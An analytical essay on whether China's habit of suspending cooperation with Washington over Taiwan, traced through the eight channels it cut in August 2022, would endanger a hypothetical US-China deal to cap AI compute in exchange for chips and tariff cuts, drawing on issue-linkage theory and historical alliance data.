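# China's suspension of cooperation over Taiwan and the risk to agreements capping AI compute

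## China's core interests, its channels with Washington, and the idea of a compensated compute cap

The Chinese government says it will not compromise on a short list of matters it calls core interests. The most important is Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims as its territory. When Beijing judges that another government has harmed a core interest, it sometimes halts cooperation with that government on unrelated subjects. In August 2022, it broke off work with Washington on climate, drugs and military safety after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taipei.

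Some researchers who fear catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence want the United States and China to limit the computing power used to develop it. China might well refuse a limit that left it behind, so a deal could have to give China benefits in another field, such as trade. The deal would have to last for years, but the two governments rarely go that long without a quarrel over Taiwan, and China has a habit of suspending cooperation during these quarrels.

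### What Beijing counts as a core interest

*China's Assertive Behavior* (2011), by the China scholar Michael Swaine, dates the first official use of "core interests" with a foreign government to January 2003, when Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan told US Secretary of State Colin Powell that Taiwan was among China's core interests. Over the next two years Beijing grew very worried that Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, would move to formal independence, and Swaine thinks this worry probably led officials to sharpen the concept. Officials did not apply the term to Tibet or Xinjiang until 2006. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, used it about China's foreign relations in one article in 2001 and 325 in 2010.

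In July 2009, at the close of two days of talks in Washington, Dai Bingguo, the state councillor responsible for foreign policy, listed the core interests China had to uphold. The State Department published the interpreter's English in *Closing Remarks for U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue*, under the name of his host, Hillary Clinton (2009). Dai put "our basic systems, our national security" first, "the sovereignty and territorial integrity" second, and "economic and social sustained development" third. In *Adhere to the Path of Peaceful Development*, Dai (2010) explained that the first item meant the leadership of the Communist Party and the socialist system, and he placed Taiwan under the second.

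The government gave a longer version of the list in its 2011 white paper on peaceful development: "state sovereignty, national security, territorial integrity and national reunification", the constitutional political system, social stability, and the "basic safeguards" of sustainable development. "Reunification" is Beijing's word for bringing Taiwan under its rule. *China's "Core Interests" and the East China Sea* (Campbell, Meick and colleagues, 2013), a study by staff of a commission that advises the US Congress, treats Dai's list and the white paper as the most authoritative statements of the general principles.

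Xi Jinping used a different phrase, "red lines", when he met President Joe Biden in Lima in November 2024. The account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), lists four: the Taiwan question, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and its "development right". In the same passage, Xi warned that neither country should undermine the other's core interests. The ministry traces the red lines to his meeting with Biden in Bali in 2022.

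Dai's order would put Taiwan second, behind the survival of the political system, but it is a poor guide to what officials raise with foreigners. Swaine found that they put most weight on sovereignty and territorial integrity and seldom mentioned the other two items as core interests. Xi listed Taiwan first in Lima. When President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xi called Taiwan "the most important issue" and warned that mishandling it would lead to "clashes and even conflicts", according to *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

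It is less clear how far the "core interest" label binds Beijing. Swaine collected official vows to "never waver, compromise, or yield" on core interests, but cautioned that strong words do not guarantee rigid conduct in every case. Officials also prefer to keep the limits of the category vague. In April 2013 a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman said that islands disputed with Japan were "of course" a core interest, but the ministry then posted a transcript saying only that the dispute "touches on" core interests. Taiwan is clearly a core interest, but Beijing still decides which foreign acts count as harm and how severely to respond.

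### Why arms sales and visits keep causing disputes

American law on arming Taiwan is in tension with American statements to Beijing. On 1 January 1979 the United States recognised Beijing and ended diplomatic relations with Taipei. Some members of Congress portrayed this as a betrayal, and Congress responded with the Taiwan Relations Act, which became law on 10 April and commits the United States to make available the weapons Taiwan needs for its self-defence. The arms sales that followed angered Beijing, so in a joint communiqué of August 1982 the Reagan administration said it intended to reduce them gradually.

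A month earlier, Reagan had privately sent Taiwan's president what people now call the Six Assurances. The Congressional Research Service's *President Reagan’s Six Assurances to Taiwan* (2026) reproduces the original cable. In it, Washington said it had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales, to consult Beijing before making them, to mediate between Beijing and Taipei, to revise the Taiwan Relations Act, or to take any position on sovereignty over Taiwan. It also said it would never press Taipei to negotiate.

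So each side can accuse the other of bad faith over the same arms shipment. American officials held that any reduction in arms sales depended on China keeping to a peaceful policy, and later administrations have concluded that China failed to reduce the threat and at times increased it, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The U.S. Government's Taiwan Policy Framework* (2026). In his 2010 essay, Dai called the sales a failure to keep one's word.

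Even a president who wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing over Taiwan would have to deal with Congress. Since 2017 Congress has passed eleven laws that refer to the Six Assurances, and a pending bill would let it review any executive move to pause arms sales to Taiwan or negotiate about them with Beijing. Members of Congress also decide on their own travel, so a president can advise the Speaker of the House against a trip to Taipei but cannot forbid it. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China and objects to official visits because they treat the island as a separate state.

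Presidents do have some leeway. Five of the six assurances in the original cable are in the past tense ("have not agreed"), and the Congressional Research Service notes that this makes it unclear how far they guide future policy. Trump has used that leeway. Before his May 2026 trip, he told reporters he would discuss arms sales with Xi, which the Taipei Times (2026) described as contrary to one of the main assurances. Congress had informally cleared an arms package worth about $14 billion that January. By November, the White House had not sent the formal notification the sale requires, and Trump had called arms sales a "very good negotiating chip".

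Bonnie Glaser and Noah Munk, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* (2026), count the current hold on US arms sales to Taiwan as the fourth major disruption in 21 years. They expect that the longer the hold lasts, the angrier Beijing will be when it ends. If they are right, the end of the hold will set off the next dispute, at a date not yet known.

### Functional cooperation and its channels

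Functional cooperation is diplomats' term for practical joint work between governments on a specific problem. A channel is a standing arrangement through which two governments talk or work together on one subject. For example, regular talks between climate officials are a channel, and the joint work on energy and emissions that they arrange is functional cooperation. At the 2009 meeting where Dai defined core interests, China and the United States completed a memorandum to expand their work on climate change, energy and the environment.

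By the time of the Lima meeting, the two presidents had restarted or set up more than 20 "communication mechanisms" in four years, according to the Chinese account. It also reports progress in fields including military contacts, counternarcotics, law enforcement, agriculture and climate change.

Beijing regards these channels as linked to Taiwan. In Lima, Xi called the one-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China, and the three joint communiqués the "political foundation" of relations with the United States. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has depicted the relationship as a mansion, with the four red lines as its foundation and mutually beneficial cooperation as one of five pillars on top. This diplomatic imagery commits Beijing to nothing specific, but it is hard to read as a promise to keep a channel open on its own merits during a dispute over Taiwan.

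### What a compute cap could limit

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Would-be regulators like compute because it is physical and because few firms can make it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. (TSMC's role also means that a war over the island would disrupt the supply of the very chips that a cap would ration.)

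A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the AI compute that a state may hold, build or use for training. Negotiators could apply it at several points:

- Chip production: a limit on how many AI chips factories make. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include one.
- Stockpiles: a limit on the total number of chips in a country.
- Cluster size: a limit on how many chips an operator may gather outside supervised sites.
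- Training runs: a limit on the number of arithmetic operations that go into training one model.

The most detailed recent draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), uses the last two. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would have applied to it. The agreement would also forbid anyone to gather more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000.

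Any of these limits would need inspections, because chips are hard to track. Epoch AI, a research group whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. So seven of the eight proposals call for on-site inspectors. China would have to let foreigners, quite possibly Americans, check on work inside its most valuable data centres.

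### Why China would ask for payment

Scher and colleagues propose the same ceilings for everyone, which would restrict the leader most, and concede that their plan gives up the American lead in AI. If negotiators instead set national quotas in proportion to the chips each country already had, the country with fewer chips would want something in return, because it would be promising to stay behind in a technology that both governments regard as a source of wealth and military power.

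Beijing could also object to such an offer on grounds Xi has already stated. In Lima, he said that neither country should try to preserve its own lead by denying the other its "legitimate right to development", which is one of his four red lines. He was not talking about compute quotas, but a permanently smaller Chinese quota would fit that description. A Chinese leader who signed would need a visible gain to justify the decision.

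China might accept a compute cap without payment if it feared the technology enough to want a limit for its own safety. Scher and colleagues argue that leaders who understood the risk of human extinction would find the political will to stop, but they admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government was that worried in 2025. Payment matters if Beijing is worried enough to consider a cap but not enough to accept one without compensation.

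Published proposals contain little about such a payment. In the main text of their draft, Scher and colleagues offer other countries benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions in reserve. They insist there that any deal must accommodate the strategic interests of the United States and China, but they set out no payment to China. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss only technical feasibility. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI resources could draw in states that are not at the frontier, but it does not link this to a lower Chinese quota.

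The closest example of compensation for a compute cap is a scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. In the scenario, an American company builds a system that can automate nearly all remote work, China threatens war, and the two governments agree to slow American development under Chinese monitoring. China might also receive the previous generation of AI models or a direct share of American growth. The burden falls mainly on the United States, so these benefits do not compensate China for a sacrifice of its own.

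### A schematic bargain

A compensated cap is a compute cap that a state accepts in return for benefits on other issues. In a simple version, China accepts a lower cap on its AI compute than the United States keeps for itself and admits inspectors to verify compliance. In return, Washington licenses the sale of a fixed quantity of advanced AI chips to China every year, within the cap, and lowers its tariffs on Chinese goods.

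This bargain is hypothetical, as no agreement caps either country's compute. AI reached the top of the agenda before Xi and Trump met in September 2026. But in *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, Charlie Campbell (2026) judged a sweeping agreement to slow the technology unlikely and saw more room for narrower cooperation on the worst risks.

Because the two governments exchange concessions yearly rather than all at signing, each always has some concession it can halt. Beijing can turn inspectors away or declare that the cap temporarily no longer applies. Washington can refuse the next round of chip licences or reimpose the tariffs. Neither would have to withdraw from the agreement, because it could instead declare a suspension, which is a halt that leaves open a later return.

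Would a dispute over Taiwan end this bargain? Suppose that in its third year the White House finally approves a large arms package for Taiwan, or another Speaker of the House visits Taipei. Beijing wants to respond in a way that hurts Washington without using force, and it could do so by suspending the inspections.

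## How linking issues creates agreements and spreads their failure

China would be practising issue linkage if it turned inspectors away from its data centres because the United States had sold missiles to Taiwan. *The Politics of Linkage* (Stein, 1980) defines this as making one's conduct on one issue "contingent upon another state's behavior in a different issue area". The agreement that let the inspectors in would also fit this definition if China had accepted the cap in exchange for chips and lower tariffs, so linkage could both create a cap and later break it.

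### Offers, punishments and hard cases

Compensatory linkage means offering a benefit on one issue to obtain a concession on another. In 1877 the British prime minister, Lord Beaconsfield, sought an alliance with Austria-Hungary against Russia and asked, "How much money do you want?", but he did not get the alliance. Punitive linkage means withdrawing cooperation on one issue because of a grievance on another, as Beijing did when it stopped climate talks over a visit to Taipei. Delinkage means continuing work on one issue whatever happens on the others. Mikhail Gorbachev did this in the late 1980s when he separated a treaty on intermediate-range missiles from a larger arms control package.

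Scholars have tried to distinguish cash payments from issue linkage, but the two are hard to separate. When American diplomats asked Yemen's president to set up a rehabilitation programme for Yemenis held at Guantánamo Bay, he asked how many dollars the United States would bring. He was adding money as a second issue to a negotiation that had been about prisoners, which is compensatory linkage.

Counting suspensions misses the threats that work. If a government threatens to halt drug cooperation over an arms sale and the sale is dropped, the cooperation continues. Punitive linkage can therefore influence a rival for years without causing a single suspension.

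The most important case for a compute cap is when one government withdraws a benefit it had given the other. Suppose Washington stops licensing chip exports to China. If it does so because inspectors found more compute in Chinese data centres than the cap allows, it is withholding its side of a compensatory bargain because China did not keep its own. If it does so because Chinese warships have surrounded Taiwan, it is using punitive linkage. The two cases differ only in the reason, which the government withdrawing the benefit announces itself.

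The political scientist Kenneth Oye made a related distinction between backscratching and blackmail. In backscratching, a government has its own reasons to do something that hurts the other side, but offers to refrain if it gets something in return. In blackmail, it has no such reasons and threatens to act only to get something for holding back. If Washington restricts chip exports because it fears that the Chinese military will use the chips, offering licences in return for a cap is backscratching. If it imposed a tariff purely to have something to trade away, offering to lift it would be blackmail.

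Two governments can easily disagree about which of these is happening. Xi treats China's development as a right, so he might see chip licences as the return of something Washington should not have withheld. If so, the Chinese government would feel it owed little in exchange, and it would have reason to fear that conceding once would invite new restrictions.

Haas's *Why Collaborate?* (1980) distinguishes tactical from substantive linkage. In tactical linkage, negotiators join intellectually unrelated issues to gain leverage. In substantive linkage, they join issues because they have come to believe that the problems belong together. Haas thought that this belief depends on knowledge, so governments may redraw the boundaries of an issue as they learn more about it. Chip licences and a compute cap are substantively linked, since inspectors would have to count the licensed chips towards the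 cap. Tariffs and a compute cap are linked only tactically, as are a Speaker's trip to Taipei and a compute cap. Beijing would probably dispute the Taipei example, because it calls its position on Taiwan the political foundation of the whole relationship.

### How a second issue can make a deal possible

Many agreements would produce an overall gain but leave one party worse off, so that party will refuse to sign. Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argued in 1979 that governments can win that party's consent by adding an issue that favors it, without having to pay it in cash.

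Suppose a low cap on China's AI compute is worth 5 to the United States and −3 to China, so China refuses. A package of chip licences and tariff cuts is worth 4 to China and −2 to the United States, so the United States refuses. If they negotiate the two together, the United States gains 3 and China gains 1, and both can sign.

In 1983, James Sebenius described this in terms of a zone of agreement, the range of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Adding an issue can create such a zone or eliminate one. If Beijing insisted that the package include an end to arms sales to Taiwan, and this made Washington worse off by 6, the American gain of 3 would become a loss of 3. Beijing would then have to offer something else or drop the demand.

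Domestic politics also limits what a government can offer. *Linkage Diplomacy* (Davis 2009) examines the alliance between Britain and Japan from 1902 to 1923. Davis argues that governments can use economic favours to reinforce security cooperation, but tend to choose favours that do not harm the ruling party's key interests. If that holds for a compute cap, Washington would offer China what the president's supporters could spare, which may not be what China wants most. Davis also points out that close security ties give a government leverage in economic talks. Once two issues are linked, either side can use the link for purposes outside the original bargain.

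### Nixon's linkage, Thompson's objection and Clinton's reversal

American presidents have tried linkage on Moscow and Beijing, with mixed results. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to a volume of State Department documents lists linkage as one of three main themes in Richard Nixon's first-term foreign policy. Nixon wrote to his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, that the Soviets "cannot expect to reap the benefits of cooperation in one area" while exploiting tension elsewhere (quoted in Shattuck 2026, *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan*).

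Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, applied this from the start. In February 1969, Nixon was about to meet the Soviet ambassador to discuss the Middle East, arms limitation, Vietnam and Berlin. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting records that Kissinger advised him to convey that "a Berlin crisis could throw a shadow over our relations", which implied that other talks could suffer without naming them.

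By the spring of 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union were preparing for a summit in Moscow while Soviet-backed North Vietnam was on the offensive. William Safire, then one of Nixon's speechwriters, wrote that Nixon's linkage in this period made a model of a DNA molecule look simple. Nixon threatened to cancel the summit to make Moscow limit its support for Hanoi. Then, two weeks before the summit was due to open, he ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours. The Soviet leaders had a good excuse for punitive linkage of their own, but they kept the weapons talks separate from the war, received Nixon and signed two arms control agreements.

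Llewellyn Thompson, a former US ambassador to Moscow, thought linking issues was the wrong approach. He told the journalist Henry Brandon that each negotiation was "another throw of the roulette ball" and that there was "no necessary connection between the throws". On this view, a diplomat should take whatever each negotiation offers and not hold up a good agreement on missiles because of bad behaviour in Vietnam. Shattuck reports that Thompson and Kissinger put their rival cases to Nixon.

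Thompson is right that nothing about missiles or Vietnam forces a government to link them. But unlike a roulette wheel, the two governments remember what happened before, and either can link the issues by choosing to. Thompson's objection is most useful as advice about a government's own conduct. Washington could follow that advice, never mention Taiwan in a negotiation about compute, and still lose the inspections because Beijing linked the two.

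Bill Clinton tried linking trade with China to human rights, but gave up within a year. Chinese goods entered the United States at ordinary tariff rates under what American law then called most-favoured-nation status, which the president had to renew annually. In 1993, four years after the Tiananmen Square massacre, Clinton made the next renewal conditional on progress in human rights. Shattuck recounts that Beijing did not make that progress. In 1994 Clinton renewed the status anyway and dropped the condition.

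The most likely explanation is that carrying out the threat would have harmed the United States too much. Higher tariffs would have hurt American importers, and Chinese retaliation would have hurt exporters. If Beijing could see this, it had little reason to change how it treated dissidents. A compensated cap would have the same problem. If Washington promised to reimpose tariffs as soon as China exceeded its quota, Beijing would question whether Washington would follow through.

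### How pooling two agreements can enforce both

No court can make the United States or China honour a treaty. An agreement between them lasts only while each expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it, and linking it to other issues can change that expectation.

In 1990 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston examined why firms that compete in several markets might find it easier to keep prices high. A firm that undercuts a rival in one market risks retaliation in all of them, so it has more to lose. Michael McGinnis had applied similar reasoning to states in 1986, using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. When the same players meet repeatedly, the fear of losing future cooperation can deter them from cheating.

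The argument needs only a little algebra. Take one government and one agreement:

1. Keeping the agreement is worth *v* to the government every year.
2. Cheating brings a one-time gain of *T*. The partner then stops cooperating for good, so the government loses *v* in every later year.
3. Governments care less about the future than about the present. Let *d* be the weight the government puts on next year. If *d* is 0.8, a benefit next year counts for 80% of the same benefit today, and a benefit the year after for 64%.
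4. The total value of future cooperation is *dv* + *d*²*v* + *d*³*v* and so on, which adds up to *v* × *d*/(1 − *d*).
5. The government keeps the agreement if *T* is no larger than this total.

When *d* is 0.8, the multiplier *d*/(1 − *d*) is 4, so cooperation holds if the gain from cheating is at most four times the yearly value of cooperating.

In another example with invented numbers, China has two agreements with the United States, a compute cap and a trade deal. The cap is worth only 2 a year to China and is tempting to break, because secret training runs could bring a large advantage. The trade deal is worth 3 a year and is less tempting to break.

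| Situation | Gain from cheating | Yearly value | Yearly value × 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap alone | 10 | 2 | 8 | Fails |
| Trade alone | 6 | 3 | 12 | Holds |
| Cap and trade pooled | 16 | 5 | 20 | Both hold |
| Trade alone, in a crisis | 11 | 3 | 12 | Holds |
| Cap and trade pooled, in a crisis | 21 | 5 | 20 | Both fail |

When the two governments pool the agreements, cheating on either one ends both. A government that would lose both for one offence might as well cheat on both at once, so the table adds the two temptations. The future of the trade deal is worth 12 and cheating on it brings only 6, which leaves a surplus of 6. Cheating on the cap brings 2 more than the cap's future is worth. Under pooling, the trade surplus covers this shortfall and leaves 4.

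The last two rows show the drawback of linking the agreements. Suppose that a crisis over Taiwan raises the gain from breaking the trade deal from 6 to 11, perhaps because Beijing now wants to use an export ban as pressure. The trade deal alone would survive, because it could absorb an increase of up to 6. The pooled deal can absorb only 4, so the increase of 5 makes both agreements fail. Linkage gave China and the United States a cap that they could not otherwise have had, but it also made their trade deal more vulnerable to a crisis.

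### When pooling fails

Pooling lets one agreement's spare enforcement power support another, but it does not increase the total. Two caps, each with a temptation of 10 and a yearly value of 2, would still fail if pooled, because their combined temptation of 20 exceeds the 16 that future cooperation is worth. Similarly, Bernheim and Whinston found that meeting in several markets does not help firms collude if all the firms and markets are identical and costs do not change with scale.

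Spagnolo's *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation* shows that linkage works differently when the value of one issue depends on the other. If the two issues are substitutes, like two suppliers of the same grain, a country can bear to lose either but not both, so the threat to end both is stronger than the two separate threats combined. If they are complements, like a lock and its key, losing one already spoils the other, so the second threat adds little. Spagnolo finds that linkage then makes cooperation harder, and that governments may do better to hand the issues to separate, independent agencies. Tariffs and a compute cap look largely separate. Chip licences are less clear, because if China had plenty of its own chips under the cap, it would not miss the American ones much.

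The example also treats the crisis as a surprise, but nobody who negotiated with Beijing would be surprised by a quarrel over Taiwan. If both governments expect some chance each year of a quarrel that ends both agreements and leaves them with nothing from either, future cooperation is worth less to them and cheating becomes more attractive. If the chance is 1 in 21, the weight on next year falls from 0.8 to about 0.76 and the multiplier from 4 to 3.2. The future of the pooled deal is then worth 3.2 × 5 = 16, exactly the gain from cheating. At any higher risk, the deal fails before a crisis happens. The 1 in 21 threshold comes from made-up payoffs, but with other payoffs the expected risk of a quarrel would still weaken a linked deal from the day both sides sign it.

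This introduces what might be called hostage risk, the chance that a government suspends an agreement to gain leverage, or to punish, in a dispute about something else. In the table, China breaks the pooled deal because cheating has become more profitable. But a government may also suspend an agreement it is happy with because the other side would hate to lose it. The more the other side gains from a package, the more leverage a government has when it threatens to suspend it. A package that compensates China for accepting a cap may also include American gains that Beijing can later threaten.

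The arithmetic also assumes that the punishment for cheating is a permanent end to all cooperation, but governments tend to reconcile. If China expected both agreements to resume after two lost years, it would lose only 5 × (0.8 + 0.64) = 7.2 by cheating and would gain 16. Even the trade deal would not hold if the punishment were that short. The United States would also face Clinton's difficulty again. It would still want the trade deal for its own sake after China had cheated on the cap, and Beijing might guess that Washington would soon restore it.

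Breaking an agreement can also harm a state outside that agreement. Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that a state that withdraws from a treaty damages its relations with the other members, who then ratify fewer agreements with it. This would give China an extra reason to stay in. But suspending cooperation may well harm a government less than withdrawing would. If so, a government that wanted to hurt a partner would have reason to choose suspension.

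Other models also give mixed results. *Linkage Politics* (Lohmann, 1997) models governments that play one game at home and another abroad. Linking the games can let spare credibility in one make up for a lack of it in the other, as in the table. But a breach at home may then trigger a breakdown abroad, and under some conditions governments do better to keep the games separate. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2001) models countries that trade and also pollute each other's air. Depending on the case, requiring every agreement to cover both subjects makes cooperation more viable, has no effect, or does harm.

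### Evidence from European alliances

Theory therefore leaves open whether linkage helps in practice, and this is difficult to test because failed negotiations leave far fewer records than signed treaties. A researcher who looked only at signed treaties could not tell whether linkage had made governments more likely to sign.

Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, dealt with this by searching diplomatic histories for alliance talks that had failed. Adding these to an existing database of alliances gave him 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European power. Of these, 181 ended in an alliance and 127 did not. He counted an offer as linkage if one side proposed to add trade cooperation or foreign aid, since governments usually negotiate these separately from alliances.

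Poast then used matching, pairing each negotiation that included a trade offer with a similar one that did not, and compared how often the two groups reached agreement. From 1860 to 1945, offers of economic cooperation raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points, a figure that also appears in his dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*. This is a very large effect, given that about four in ten negotiations failed.

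The true effect is probably smaller. Historians may not have recorded linkage offers in talks that failed, which would make linkage look more successful than it was. When Poast allowed for this, the largest effect consistent with his data and assumptions fell to 23 points. The relevant sample is also small, since only 20 of the 308 negotiations included an economic offer, and only 12 of those offers were about trade.

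The result does not hold for every period either. Poast started in 1860 because Britain and France signed a major free trade treaty that year, after which open trade became an accepted tool of European diplomacy. When he ran a similar comparison for 1815 to 1859, matching on factors such as army size and shared borders, trade offers reduced the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points. He warned that this rested on very few cases, but it fits his explanation that linkage works when the other side values what is on offer. Many Europeans in the earlier period suspected that free trade was a British scheme to ruin their industries. Beijing might have similar doubts about American chips if it thought buying them would keep its own chipmakers weak.

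George Downs and his colleagues would expect states to add issues mainly when they were going to agree anyway. If so, the trade offers Poast studied were a sign that talks were going well and did not cause the agreements. Matching reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because researchers cannot measure how much two foreign ministers privately wanted a deal. James Morrow argued that the other side may read an offer of linkage as a sign of weakness and hold out for more, which may be one reason such offers were so rare.

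This evidence concerns whether governments reach an agreement. There is less evidence on whether linking issues makes agreements last, as a compute cap would need to. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast 2013) studies the alliances of buffer states, such as interwar Poland, which lie between two countries that are fighting or have recently fought. These alliances are a hard case because a buffer state is in constant danger of invasion, which gives its allies strong reasons to abandon it. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their allies, and fewer attacks and invasions, than those whose alliances did not.

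*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006) covers how 304 two-party alliances from 1816 to 1989 ended. About a third (34%) ended because a member violated the terms, and another quarter because the members replaced the alliance with a new agreement. In the published version of the study, alliances linked to other areas of cooperation were less likely to be violated. Linkage was not the study's main subject, and it did not test whether linkage caused the lower risk.

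Their main finding is that leaders tend to end alliances early when the circumstances that made them worthwhile change, for example when a member becomes much stronger or weaker, or when an outside threat recedes. Chips offered to China in return for a lower cap could lose their value in the same way. If Chinese factories became able to make equally good chips, Beijing would be accepting the lower cap in return for something it no longer needed.

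These alliances differ greatly from a bargain between Washington and Beijing. Poast's later book gives more weight to whether would-be allies have compatible war plans, and says that 1815 to 1945 is probably a better guide to this century than most of the Cold War. Tongfi Kim, a reviewer in *Roundtable XII-7* (Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues, 2021), doubts that the earlier period is the better guide. He points to nuclear weapons, the number of alliances since 1945 between very unequal partners, and the end of colonial empires, which may have changed how trade and alliances relate.

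The more serious difference for a compute cap is that allies usually share an enemy, while China and the United States would each be signing with its main rival. Allies who break an agreement typically do so by failing to join a war. Beijing would be suspending an agreement that both sides had kept, over Taiwan, which the agreement did not mention. None of these studies counts such cases.

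## The eight channels cut in August 2022 and how they were restored

In August 2022, Beijing halted work with Washington on eight subjects at once because of a visit to Taiwan. The dates of the halt and most of the restarts are public, which makes it possible to trace the suspension from beginning to end and examine what Washington lost during it and what it gave up to end it.

### The visit and the list of 5 August

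Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, first planned to visit Taipei in April 2022. Pacific Forum recounts that she postponed the trip after catching COVID-19, and that a Chinese spokesman said she should cancel it. She arrived on 2 August and left the next day. Shattuck describes the response to the previous visit by a Speaker, Newt Gingrich's in 1997, as relatively muted.

This time the Chinese military held live-fire drills around the island. *China cuts off vital U.S. contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit* (Knickmeyer, Rising and Miller, 2022) reported that more than 100 warplanes and 10 warships took part in the first two days. Five missiles landed in Japan's exclusive economic zone.

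On 5 August, the Foreign Ministry added eight "countermeasures" aimed at the American government. They appear in this order in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022):

1. Theatre commanders' talk: a call between the admiral who runs US Indo-Pacific Command, which directs American forces across the region, and the general in charge of one of China's regional commands.
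2. Defence Policy Coordination Talks: a yearly meeting of defence officials that began in 2005 and had lately concentrated on managing crises.
3. Military Maritime Consultative Agreement meetings: sessions at which officers review dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft and discuss how to avoid more.
4. Repatriation of illegal immigrants: China's acceptance of its own citizens whom the United States wants to deport.
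5. Legal assistance in criminal matters: help with gathering evidence for each other's prosecutions.
6. Transnational crime: joint police work on crimes that cross borders.
7. Counternarcotics: work against drug trafficking, above all in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that traffickers often make from Chinese chemicals.
8. Climate change: talks on cutting emissions, led by a special envoy on each side.

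*The 2022 Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (Scobell, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by an American and a Chinese institute, reports that American officials and analysts inferred from the speed of Beijing's reaction that planning had begun in April, four months earlier. That inference fits the military drills better than the list of eight channels, which was too short to need months of preparation.

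The ministry "cancelled" the three military items and "suspended" the other five, without explaining the difference. The Chinese text, which appears in the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan* (2022), makes the same distinction, so the translation did not introduce it. The Diplomat took "suspension" to imply that a halt might be temporary, which would make the military cancellations the harsher measure.

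The choice between "cancel" and "suspend" may simply reflect ordinary usage, since people cancel a meeting or a phone call and suspend work that is under way. In the Chinese text, the first item cancels only the arranging of a call. Climate talks fit this explanation less well because they also consist of meetings, but the envoys had been in regular contact, so the talks could count as work under way. In effect, all eight measures were suspensions, because the three cancelled military exchanges all later took place and Beijing did not withdraw from any agreement.

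### What Beijing left alone

Beijing left trade off the list. Knickmeyer and colleagues noted that Beijing wanted Biden to lift Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods, and halting economic talks would have made that harder. The Diplomat observed that trade was arguably China's top priority in the relationship, while the eight subjects listed were priorities of the Biden administration.

The most senior military lines, between the defence ministers and between the chiefs of staff, also still existed, although Chinese officers had not answered them that week, according to the South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi’s Taiwan trip*. An American official told reporters that Washington read the silence as displeasure and did not think China had severed the line, according to the Taipei Times. Jacob Stokes, a Washington security analyst interviewed in Xue (2022),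 *US, China Trade Accusations Over Beijing’s Military Action Around Taiwan*, described the cancelled talks as lower-level, more scripted and better at building understanding over time.

The climate measure was also narrow. It stopped talks with the United States, but China kept its own emissions targets and its seat in the United Nations climate negotiations. Beijing could therefore punish Washington without abandoning a policy it wanted for its own reasons. It could not separate the two in this way with a compute cap that it had accepted only for what the United States agreed to do in return.

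### How the channels came back

Climate contacts returned first. When Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, three months after the cut, they agreed that senior officials should resume working together on climate change.

The military channels also seemed about to be restored. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin met his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia that same month, and they agreed that operational commanders should talk. But the following March, Admiral John Aquilino, then head of Indo-Pacific Command, said he was still waiting for an answer to his request for a call and had "not received a 'no'" (Defense News, *US, Chinese commands in Pacific aren’t talking, says Indo-Pacific boss*, 2023).

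In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed the United States, and China's defence minister refused to take Austin's call about it (The Washington Times, 2024). The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2023) states that China's refusal to talk "only sharpened" that year. The one exception came in April 2023, when the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, asked for American help in getting Chinese diplomats out of the fighting in Khartoum, and the Pentagon sent it evacuation routes.

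The main breakthrough came when Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, fifteen months after the cut. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) lists the resumption of drug cooperation, high-level military communication, the defence policy talks, the maritime meetings and calls between theatre commanders. It does not mention repatriation, legal assistance or general work on transnational crime. Repatriation had resumed by mid-2024, with the United States again flying Chinese deportees home by charter.

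| Channel | Condition before the cut | Return | Months after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
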